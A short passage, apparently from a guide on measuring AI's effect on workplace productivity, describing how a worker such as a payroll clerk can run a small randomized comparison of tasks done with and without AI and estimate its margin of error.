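| Who did the work, the person or AI | Weak, with no agreed unit | Have the worker mark what AI wrote, what they changed and what they decided |

Workers can make the comparison themselves if they still have tasks they are willing to do without AI. The payroll clerk, for example, could process time sheets from 20 building sites, using AI for ten chosen at random, and record the minutes each site takes, including corrections. If the times for similar sites typically vary by about ten minutes, the estimated saving per site would have a margin of error of about nine minutes. The clerk could then detect a saving of 20 minutes per site, but not one of five.
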